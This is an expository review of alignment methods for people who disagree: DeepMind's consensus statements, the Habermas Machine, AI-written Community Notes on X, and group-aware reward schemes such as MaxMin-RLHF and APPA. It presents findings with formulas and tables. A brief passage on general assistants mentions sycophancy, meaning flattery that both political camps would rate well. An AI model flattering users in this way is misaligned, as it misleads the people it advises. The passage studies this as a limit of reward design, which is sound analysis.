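A bridging score can only rate existing texts. If every proposed note or statement puts off one side, scoring can filter them all out but can't produce a better one. Language models can write many drafts within seconds, which makes it practical to search for one that people who usually disagree would all accept.

Developers first collect opinions or ratings from people who disagree with each other. They use this data to train a reward model that predicts how a particular person, or kind of person, would rate a new text. They then combine the predictions into one score for each draft, and either pick the highest-scoring draft or train the language model to write high-scoring drafts more often. The reward model is the main difference from ordinary RLHF, in which an answer gets the same score whoever reads it.

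### Statements for small groups

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the whole process, built at DeepMind. The model, a version of the company's 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla, took a few people's opinions on a political question as input and wrote a statement for the group to endorse.

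In groups of four or five, people in the UK each wrote a short opinion on questions such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" They then rated draft statements from 1 to 7 for agreement and, separately, for quality. Across training and testing, 3,211 people took part. During training, the model often left out one or two members' opinions when it wrote a draft, but the whole group still rated it, so the data included many ratings from people whose opinions had been omitted.

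The reward model takes a question, one person's opinion and a draft, and predicts how much that person would agree with the draft. It learned from pairs of drafts that the same person had rated differently. The model needs only a paragraph in the person's own words, whereas Community Notes needs a history of ratings to place someone on its scale.

Bakker and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model itself on drafts that people had rated highly for quality. They did not select these drafts for agreement, because they wanted the model to keep producing a range of positions. For each question, the finished system wrote 16 drafts and picked the one with the highest predicted welfare, according to the formula

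$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight goes to the people who agree least. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks drafts in the same order as the product rule, and as $\alpha$ grows without limit it becomes the minimum, as in maximin. The three rules can all disagree, as in this invented example with four people:

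| Draft | Predicted agreement | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 2 | 5.75 | 5.12 | 2 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 4 | 5.50 | 5.42 | 4 |
| C | 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5.25 | 5.23 | 5 |

The average picks A, the geometric mean picks B and the minimum picks C.

In Bakker and colleagues' experiment, however, the choice of rule made no reliable difference. When people rated statements chosen by each of the three rules, no rule came out best on its own measure. The one clear difference was that the averaging rule produced higher agreement from each group's least satisfied member than the minimum rule, which is meant to raise that member's agreement. The researchers suggest that the average already favours statements dissenters can accept, so all three rules give similar results. Drafts like A may also have been rare, because every draft was an attempt at consensus. Another possible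 reason is that the minimum depends on a single prediction, so one mistake can decide the outcome.

Their main system therefore used the average. Strictly speaking, this is approval optimisation, applied to a small group whose members often disagree. It resembles bridging because the model takes everyone's opinion as input and gives each person equal weight, but the rule still allows a majority to prevail. In one published example, three people opposed a ban on smoking at home and one supported it. The winning statement backed a ban in public places but not in the home. The three opponents agreed with the statement, and the supporter somewhat disagreed.

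### How well the statements did

The system outperformed versions of Chinchilla that were only prompted. In a test with 224 people, groups agreed with its statements more on average in 82% of comparisons with a version given no examples, and in 80% of comparisons with a version given three. Participants also preferred the best of its three statements to the best of the other members' opinions 65% of the time, although those members had been stating their own views rather than looking for common ground.

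On questions that divided the group, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for the same fine-tuned model without the final selection step. This is a useful gain, but the full system still failed to get everyone's agreement in most of these rounds.

The statements depended on who was in the group, so the model was not just writing something pleasant that anybody would like. People whose opinions the model had not seen agreed with the statements about half a point less, on the seven-point scale, than people whose opinions it had seen, though both sets of people rated the quality of the statements about the same. Bakker and colleagues did not train the model to be accurate, and they warn that a consensus statement could contain false information.

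### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a later product of the same research programme. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The system adds a round of criticism. Members of a small group, typically five people, privately write their opinions, rank the statements that the system offers, and critique the winner. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, which the group also ranks. Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another.

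The system also chooses between its drafts differently, by turning each member's predicted agreement into a ranking and holding a simulated election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, prefers rankings to scores because they do not require anyone to judge whether one person's "strongly agree" means as much as another's, and because people gain less by exaggerating their feelings. The voting rule also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

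Rankings do not protect minorities, though. Under the Schulze method, the essay's example of a suitable rule, a draft always wins if a majority ranks it above every other draft. In the table above, A would win because three of the four people like it best, however strongly the fourth dislikes it. Any fairness to minorities in the machine's statements has to come from how it writes the drafts and from the critiques.

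The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK in total. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. Mediators received training and could earn a bonus each time the group liked their statement best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after adjustment for length.

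This is a respectable result, but the human mediators were ordinary participants, so it doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced professional mediator. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in whether the statements summed up the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques seem to have helped. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have liked a statement more because they had put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but only one version of the machine was given them. People still ranked the statements from that version higher.

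### Whether the groups became less divided

Tessler and colleagues also asked people for their own positions before and after deliberating. They measured a group's agreement as the percentage on the larger side minus the percentage on the smaller, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose after people deliberated with the machine, but not after they exchanged opinions without a mediator.

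This measure counts any move to the larger side as progress. If the lone dissenter in a group of five gives in, the score goes from 60 to 100, just as it would if the group had found a compromise. Support for the majority position did increase, but the score would rise whether the dissenters had heard good arguments or a fluent "group statement" had made them feel that their own view was unusual.

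According to the Knight essay, the machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers. Its revised statements gave minority views more weight than that, yet people still moved towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a demographically representative sample of UK residents and found that separate groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues. Bias in the AI could produce the same pattern, but they report that it does not explain the shifts.

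The Knight essay points out that the reward model may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The simulated election would then predict their votes less accurately. Participants later cast real votes, but only on the drafts that the simulation selected.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. The Habermas Machine does little for those relationships, because each person deals privately with software and nobody has to answer anyone else. The unmediated groups did no better at reducing division, but a brief exchange of opinions between strangers is a poor substitute for a citizens' assembly, where people spend days together.

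### Learning from Community Notes ratings

Recruiting raters is expensive. Bakker's team spent about £46,000 on its participants, whereas Community Notes already has more than 200 million ratings from volunteers, and X publishes them. Supernotes, a 2025 project by Soham De, Michiel Bakker and two colleagues, used a language model to combine several proposed notes on a post into one better note. It also predicted how different kinds of users would rate the combined note. The researchers tested Supernotes with recruited participants, not on X.

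Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, went further by proposing to train language models directly on the ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Models and people would both write notes, but only people would rate them. A reward model would learn from the ratings to predict how different types of rater would respond to a new note. Software would then calculate the note intercept from these simulated ratings and use it as the reward for training the language model.

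A simpler design would predict the intercept directly. Li and colleagues say little about why they instead predict ratings by type of rater, but the scoring formula suggests a good reason. A note's intercept depends partly on how many ratings it receives, so a model trained on final scores would partly learn which posts attract many raters. Predicting ratings avoids this because the formula can then be applied as if every note had the same audience.

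Predicting individual ratings also provides far more training data, because one note may have dozens of ratings but only one final score. Developers can see which raters are likely to object to a draft, and they can change the rule for combining the predictions without training a new reward model.

The intercept is a weaker bridging reward than it seems. If the simulated panel is evenly balanced, the intercept depends on the average of the two sides' ratings, not on the lower one. A note predicted to get 0.8 from each side earns the same reward as a note predicted to get 1.0 from one side and 0.6 from the other. Training on this reward would therefore favour a change that raised the left's rating by 0.2 and lowered the right's by 0.1. Giving the two camps equal weight does protect the smaller one from being outnumbered, but a reward based on the lower of the two ratings would do more to win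 acceptance from both.

Li and colleagues are more concerned that a model trained only to maximise the predicted intercept could settle on a single "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style, framing or line of research, so that the model keeps discovering better ways to write. They present the whole scheme as a research agenda and do not report training a model.

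### AI writers on X

X admitted the first AI note writer on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains how the programme works. Anyone can apply to run an AI writer, which first has to produce 50 test notes. Software checks that the links work and that the notes aren't abusive, and a classifier trained on past ratings estimates whether contributors would find the notes opinionated or off the point. X labels the notes of approved writers as AI-generated and shows them to the same human raters as everyone else's.

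An AI writer's daily note limit depends on its "hit rate", the share of its recent notes that become Helpful minus the share that become Not Helpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to produce notes that both sides accept, whether or not they use ratings to train a model. By mid-2026, 65 accounts had started the process, 32 had published at least one note, and 19 were still active.

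Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one of these writers from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini wrote the note or declined to write one. They prompted the models for sources from across the political spectrum but did not train either model on Community Notes ratings. The study therefore tests whether AI notes can win support from both sides, not whether bridging works as a training signal.

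Li and Bakker's AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on those posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors, whom Li and Bakker sorted into three groups by rater factor. The table shows the percentage of each note's ratings that were Helpful, averaged across notes.

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11 points |
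| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 13 points |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 6 points |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, but the gain was smallest on the right. Left and right raters had rated the human notes almost equally, whereas the left rated the AI notes about six points higher than the right did. A score that depends on the average of the two sides would show a clear improvement, even though the change was also a small move away from neutrality.

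Li and Bakker also modelled individual ratings, on the scale from 0 to 1. They estimated that AI notes had an advantage of 0.104 among raters at the centre, which shrank towards both extremes, faster on the right. In their equation, the advantage falls to zero at a rater factor of about +0.55 and is negative beyond that, while on the left it lasts until about −1. These points are rough, because a simple curve fitted to all raters can be misleading at the ends, but they suggest that the AI notes appealed less to strongly right-wing contributors than the group averages imply. This is perhaps partly because the AI writer cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes much more often than human writers did.

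### Better ratings but fewer Helpful notes

Despite their higher ratings, only 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. This is probably because fewer people saw the AI notes. X offers a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it, while people can write a note as soon as they see the post. On posts that received both kinds, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note arrived. The median AI note got 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

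Those numbers are enough to change whether a note passes the threshold of 0.40. Under the assumptions used earlier to score notes with few ratings, a note that 75% of raters on each side find helpful scores about 0.46 with 51 ratings and passes, but scores about 0.37 with 22 ratings and fails.

To make the comparison fairer, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, so that all the notes on a post had the same raters. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. This analysis used 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes, or about eight per note. With so few ratings, only 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes reached the threshold, a difference that could easily be chance.

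The gap between AI and human notes was smaller in other comparisons. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4% of the rest. Among notes written within an hour of each other, 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human notes became Helpful. When Li and Bakker compared the scores X had calculated and weighted every post equally, the AI note won only 46.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 42.8% to 50.1%).

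A prompted language model seems to write notes about as well as X's volunteers do, and possibly a little better. That is impressive, since the model can write far more of them. Its characteristic fault was correcting jokes, satire and personal opinions as though they were factual claims. Among raters who were not fully satisfied, 36.6% said the AI note was not needed, compared with 25.7% for human notes, but they were about equally likely to call the two kinds of note incorrect. These results all rest on contributors' opinions, and the study did not separately check whether the notes were true.

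### X's own writer

The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, is run by X's own Community Notes team, now part of SpaceXAI, which has published its code. Miller and colleagues report that from 2 to 29 June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. Compared with all other writers combined, its notes were thus about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful, and it produced nearly four times as many Helpful notes per rating.

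The paper's six authors all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so these are the company's figures for its own product. Some outside evidence supports the general picture. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 analysis in which the journalist Alexios Mantzarlis found that eight AI bots were writing half of X's notes. Miller and colleagues say that he also found a higher rate of Helpful notes among AI writers than among people.

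The Community Writer writes notes with two models, a standard version of Grok with detailed instructions and CN Grok, which the company trained further on Community Notes data. That makes CN Grok the closest public example of the training that Li and colleagues proposed. The writer takes up to three drafts from each model and uses a classifier to pick the best of each set, much as Bakker's system picked one of 16. A third version of Grok, trained to predict which notes will become Helpful, then helps reject weak drafts.

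Very little is public about how the company trained CN Grok. The paper says that the model was trained to write notes people would find helpful, using information about what people had found helpful before. It does not say whether the reward was a predicted intercept, a set of predicted ratings by type of rater, or a measure of whether similar notes had become Helpful. These rewards could produce quite different models. Rewarding a predicted intercept could sacrifice some approval on one side for more on the other. Using predicted ratings by type of rater could avoid that if the developers combined the ratings differently. Rewarding the success of similar notes could teach the model to look for easy topics. Outside researchers would find it hard to run their own version because X's terms forbid using its content to train a frontier model.

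It is also unclear how much of the writer's success comes from this training. Much of that success comes from choosing posts and discarding drafts. In the largest stream of posts that X offers to AI writers, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981. Another model tracks incoming ratings and can delete an unpromising note after only three, which largely explains why the writer uses so few ratings. Miller and colleagues evaluate the system as a whole and acknowledge that they can say little about the merits of different writing techniques.

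The company may be able to run a good test. On a random 10% of posts, the system was allowed to submit a note from the standard Grok alongside one from CN Grok. Comparing the accuracy and ratings of the two sets of notes would show whether the extra training helped, at least on posts where both models produced a note good enough to submit.

The effect on Community Notes has been large. The daily number of Helpful notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a Helpful note had only AI-written notes, and 30% had only human-written ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% figure to mean that contributors saw the AI note, thought it was good and felt no need to write another. Some probably did, but others may never have considered writing a note, or may have lost interest because an AI usually writes one first.

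### From notes and statements to general assistants

Bridging has a fairly good record for choosing between drafts. Bakker's comparison with and without the selection step is direct evidence, and the Knight essay reports that the simulated election contributed most to the Habermas Machine's results. The evidence for bridging as a training reward is much weaker, because CN Grok is the only deployed example and has not been publicly compared with an untrained model. Chinchilla also dates from 2022, and a current model with good instructions can already match human note writers, so training may now add less than the early experiments suggest.

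Errors in a bridging reward also do unusually little harm when it is used for notes and group statements, because people from both sides vote on the text before it is accepted. If the reward model wrongly predicts that conservatives will like a note, conservatives reject it and the only loss is some wasted ratings. An assistant such as ChatGPT sends its answer straight to one user. If the reward model is wrong about how other people would see that answer, the error could go unnoticed indefinitely because those people will never read it.

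A bridging reward would probably do little about sycophancy either, at least if the groups were political. People on the left and the right both like praise for their business plans, so flattery could score well with both. In a personal quarrel, the useful divide is between the user and the other person. Developers could try training a reward model to predict how both of them would rate the advice, which would address the harm that Cheng and colleagues found more directly than a panel of Democrats and Republicans could. None of the studies of notes or group statements tested this.

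Some requests don't call for common ground. A user who wants help with a speech in favour of rent control has no use for one that landlords would also accept, so a model trained to write only what both sides accept would serve that user badly.

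## Training rewards that keep groups separate

An assistant can take account of people who disagree without writing only what they would all accept. Developers can learn each group's preferences separately and then combine them by a rule they have chosen. Ordinary RLHF also combines preferences, but without anyone choosing the rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative set of contractors optimises an implicit rule for combining preferences, not society's preferences.

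### How pooling erases a minority

In the earlier example, a firm 60–40 split among labellers gave a reward gap of only 0.41. That looks harmless, but training magnifies it. RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained model's probability for each answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model's, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the KL divergence) measures how far apart the two are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds of the majority's answer become (60/40)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the answer preferred by 60%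 of labellers 98% of the time.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the pooled reward as the utility of a single "mythical" user whose tastes best explain choices made by many people. When there are more than two answers, this user ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. This is the Borda count, a voting rule, and its result depends on which answers the labellers compared.

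### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proposed that a reward model should predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In one version it predicts a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that $a$ beats $b$ is the chance that a random draw from $a$'s range exceeds one from $b$'s:

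$$P(a \text{ beats } b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a-m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The training data are the same pooled choices as before, with no record of who made them.

Comparing one pair of answers cannot show how much rewards vary between people, because an answer can win 60% of the time whether people are divided over it or everyone slightly prefers it. Comparing each answer with several others can reveal the difference. In the invented example below, 60% of people give the divisive answer a reward of 4 and the rest give it −4, while everyone gives the lukewarm answer 0.4. Each is compared with three answers that everyone scores the same, at −2, 0 and 2.

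| Answer | Beats the weak answer | Beats the average answer | Beats the strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive | 65% | 60% | 53% |
| Lukewarm | 92% | 60% | 17% |

The divisive answer does about equally well against any opponent, and only a wide spread fits that pattern.

The spread of scores gives the trainer a choice that a single score does not. The divisive answer has a higher mean than the lukewarm one (0.8 against 0.4), so ordinary training would favour it. But its tenth percentile is −4, against 0.4 for the lukewarm answer. Training on a low percentile would therefore favour the lukewarm answer, and the developer would not need to know anyone's group. Alternatively, the assistant could ask a clarifying question whenever the spread is wide.

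A wide spread of scores doesn't show why people disagree. They may have different values, they may have read an ambiguous prompt differently, or some may have been judging helpfulness and others safety. The spread also doesn't identify who dislikes the answer, and a rule based on the tenth percentile can ignore any group smaller than a tenth of the public.

### Raising the lowest group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, keep the groups apart throughout. They fit one reward model for each group. If nobody knows which labeller belongs where, an algorithm alternates between assigning labellers to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting the models. They then train a single language model on the maximin rule. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, write the objective as

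$$\max_\pi\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise it. Once another group is lowest, training turns to that one.

The minimum applies to each group's average over all prompts and answers, so an individual answer can still displease a group. In the earlier example, the compromise Q had 60% approval in group A and 55% in group B. A model that gives Q 95% of the time and B's favourite, R, the other 5% gets 57% from both groups, which is better than Q alone by this measure. A group can also get consistently bad answers on one subject if it gets good ones on others.

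Chakraborty and colleagues reported that the method raised win rates by an average of more than 16% over conventional RLHF, and by over 33% for minority groups, without worse results for the majority. They tested it on GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2.

### Groups with little data

Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the smaller experiments, in which a majority of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. With less data, the method correctly prioritised the worst-off group but had too few examples to learn that group's preferences well.

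Their remedy assumes that groups have something in common. Each group's reward parameters $\theta_u$ are a mixture of shared traits:

$$\theta_u=B\,w_u$$

The matrix $B$ describes the traits and is estimated from everyone's choices, while the weights $w_u$ set how much each trait matters to group $u$. A small group's data therefore only has to determine its weights. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset, not just the group's share. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, that is a tenfold difference.

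They compared the two methods on film reviews, using GPT-2, and on school mathematics problems, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the film task, the majority's score was based on brevity, while the minority's was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the mathematics task, correctness made up 20% of each group's score, and the rest was brevity for the majority and step-by-step Socratic explanation for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score.

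| Minority share of data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A model trained on the true scores reached 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so both methods could still improve considerably.

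Sharing across groups clearly helps when the minority is tiny. When the minority made up 15% or 20% of the data in the mathematics task, separate reward models did better, presumably because they had enough data of their own. But the mathematics scores are erratic. MaxMin did worse with 5% of the data than with 1%, and SharedRep did worse at 20% than at 1%, which suggests that chance differences between training runs affected the results. The groups were also defined by formulas that shared a component by design, and real groups may have less in common.

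Another drawback of the maximin rule is that training has to work out which group is lowest. In Mukherjee and colleagues' bound on the number of comparisons this takes, the part that depends on the gap between groups grows about 16-fold when their measure of that gap is halved.

### Giving every group some weight

A rule that follows only the lowest group learns nothing from the others at that step. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, short for Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment, instead give every group some weight and adjust the weights during training. For each group $g$ they keep a running average $h_g$ of its past rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and set

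$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{k}e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

A group whose running average is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times its weight. The reward for training is then

$$R=\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of groups and $r_g$ is the current reward from group $g$. With many groups, every $\alpha_g r_g$ is small and $R$ behaves much like a weighted average. When the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the method switches to a plain average.

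Srewa and colleagues tested this on two opinion-survey datasets. One has 2,554 questions from international surveys, with countries as the groups, and the other covers demographic groups in the United States. The model gave a percentage for each answer to a question, and each group's reward measured how close these percentages were to the group's own. They used Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). Each cell below gives the average score across groups, followed by the lowest group's score.

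| Groups and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.839, 0.812 | 0.834, 0.808 | 0.861, 0.843 |
| Countries, Llama | 0.826, 0.802 | 0.826, 0.801 | 0.848, 0.834 |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.726, 0.706 | 0.810, 0.786 | 0.824, 0.809 |
| US groups, Gemma | 0.860, 0.823 | 0.858, 0.828 | 0.872, 0.842 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.859, 0.824 | 0.856, 0.811 | 0.872, 0.841 |

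The exception was Qwen on the American groups, where the minimum rule had the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780. The headline claim, that APPA improves the lowest group's score by up to 28% over the average rule, comes from a different task, in which Gemma ranked the answers. In the table, the improvement is between 2% and 4%, except for Qwen on countries, where it is 15%. On the ranking task with American groups, the minimum rule gave the lowest group a slightly higher score than APPA did for both Llama and Qwen.

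More surprisingly, in three of the five rows the lowest-scoring group scored lower under the minimum rule than under the average rule, even though the minimum rule is meant to raise that group's score. As with Bakker's consensus statements, the reason may be that the rule relies on one estimate at a time.

The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so it gives little evidence of how the rules would affect written answers. It also used another model's predictions of each group's opinions as targets, because many countries had answered only some of the questions.

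### What comparisons cannot reveal

MaxMin-RLHF and APPA address the concern that pooled training neglects minorities. Gölz and colleagues asked whether it serves even the average user well. The usual argument for taking the average as the goal is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) explains that the theorem assumes that individuals and society both meet certain standards of rational choice, and that society treats everyone alike and is indifferent between options whenever all individuals are. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

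Gölz and colleagues measure a method's failure by its distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\text{worst case of}\;\;\frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method attains}}$$

A distortion of 2 means that, for some population, the method gives people only half the average utility they could have had. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. Each person chooses between two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own utilities multiplied by $\beta$. The larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably people choose the answer they like better.

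Some distortion is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison, even when the total number of comparisons is unlimited. Suppose $\beta$ is 5 and one answer is worth 1 to a fifth of the public and nothing to everyone else. The other answers are each worth nothing to that fifth and 0.1 to everyone else. The fifth nearly always choose their favourite, while the rest choose against it only 62% of the time because their preference is weak. Every pairing therefore comes out at about 50–50, so the comparisons can't be used to tell that the favourite is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08.

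No method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Share of the best average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 5.00 | 20% |

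More consistent choices make it harder to tell how much people care, because someone who always picks the better answer does so whether the difference is huge or trivial. Occasional mistakes help because people make them more often when the difference is small.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time, rather than fitting a reward. RLHF does worse, with a distortion of at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, roughly twice the limit. Its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the trained model has to stay close to the starting model.

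A numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' proof shows how. Suppose $\beta$ is again 5 and there are three possible answers. For 97% of people, answer C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth nothing. For the other 3%, B is worth 1 and the other answers are worth nothing. Labellers almost always compare A and B with C rather than with each other, and C usually wins. B still wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, because its few supporters almost always choose it, while A wins 3.2%. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although A is worth 0.19 on average and B only 0.03. This does no harm if the language model can give C. But if the starting model almost never gives C and the trained model has to stay close to it, only A and B are realistic options, and RLHF favours B. Pooling can therefore also serve a tiny minority at the majority's expense.

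### How bad is RLHF for the average user?

RLHF has a reasonable defence, and much of it comes from the same paper. Distortion describes the worst possible population, not a typical one. RLHF does well when choices are noisy. If $\beta$ is 1 and the trained model can move freely, its distortion is at most 1.17. The exponential result also requires labellers to compare answers that the starting model would rarely produce. In the standard procedure, as Mukherjee and colleagues describe it, both answers in each comparison come from the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case, and the only lower bound they know of is the one that grows like $\beta$.

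When the comparisons resemble what the model will actually say, RLHF therefore looks like a tolerable but imperfect way to serve the average user. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), giving slightly more weight to one source of training data may raise total welfare, while giving more to another may lower it. RLHF only ensures that these effects cancel out on average, whereas each effect would be zero if the weights were the best possible.

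None of this answers the complaint about minorities, and a maximin policy may itself have high distortion because it gives up average utility by design.

### Guarantees for every group

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, drop the assumption that everyone must get the same mix of answers. They still assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model and that each person makes one comparison, but they add the assumption that the assistant knows which groups each user belongs to, during and after training. Groups can overlap, so the same user may be grouped with women, parents and experts.

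Their algorithm keeps a separate mix of answers for each group and gives each user a weighted blend of their groups' mixes. Each comparison updates the mixes of all the groups that the person who made it belongs to. With enough data, each group's distortion stays within the limit that Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. A group's distortion approaches 1, meaning no loss, if nearly all its members share a favourite answer that the model can give, because there is then little disagreement that the comparisons could fail to capture.

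Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithms on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Each algorithm learned from one simulated comparison per person and was scored against the ratings. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning, which pools everyone's comparisons, served that group worse than random choice. A second test used six answers to why the sky is blue, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rated while playing 16 different personas. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.07 with the new algorithm, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with random choice.

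Both tests were small and exploratory, and they used a fixed menu of options instead of a language model writing freely. Small groups also still require a lot of data, because the error in a group's guarantee depends on how many of its members the data include. Reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons overall as it does for the whole population.

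The larger problem is that this is personalisation. It suits preferences about coffee or how technical an explanation should be, but giving each political camp only its own favourite also counts as a success under the distortion measure.

### The veto objection

A method that gives everyone the same model has to trade groups off against each other, and the maximin rule does so in an extreme way. Suppose one policy gives a group of 95 people an average reward of 0.90 and a group of five people 0.30, while another gives them 0.35 and 0.31. The maximin rule prefers the second policy because the worse-off group gets 0.31 rather than 0.30. Under this rule, that gain of 0.01 for five people outweighs any loss to the other 95 that leaves their average above 0.30.

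Defenders can reply that an average gives the majority much the same power, and that the penalty for leaving the starting model limits how far any group can pull the answers. Both points are fair, but neither justifies the trade in the example. A better reply is to soften the rule. Srewa and colleagues describe a family of rules, due to Park and colleagues, that runs from the average to the minimum, as the welfare formula used by Bakker's team does:

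$$R_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}e^{\alpha r_g}\right)$$

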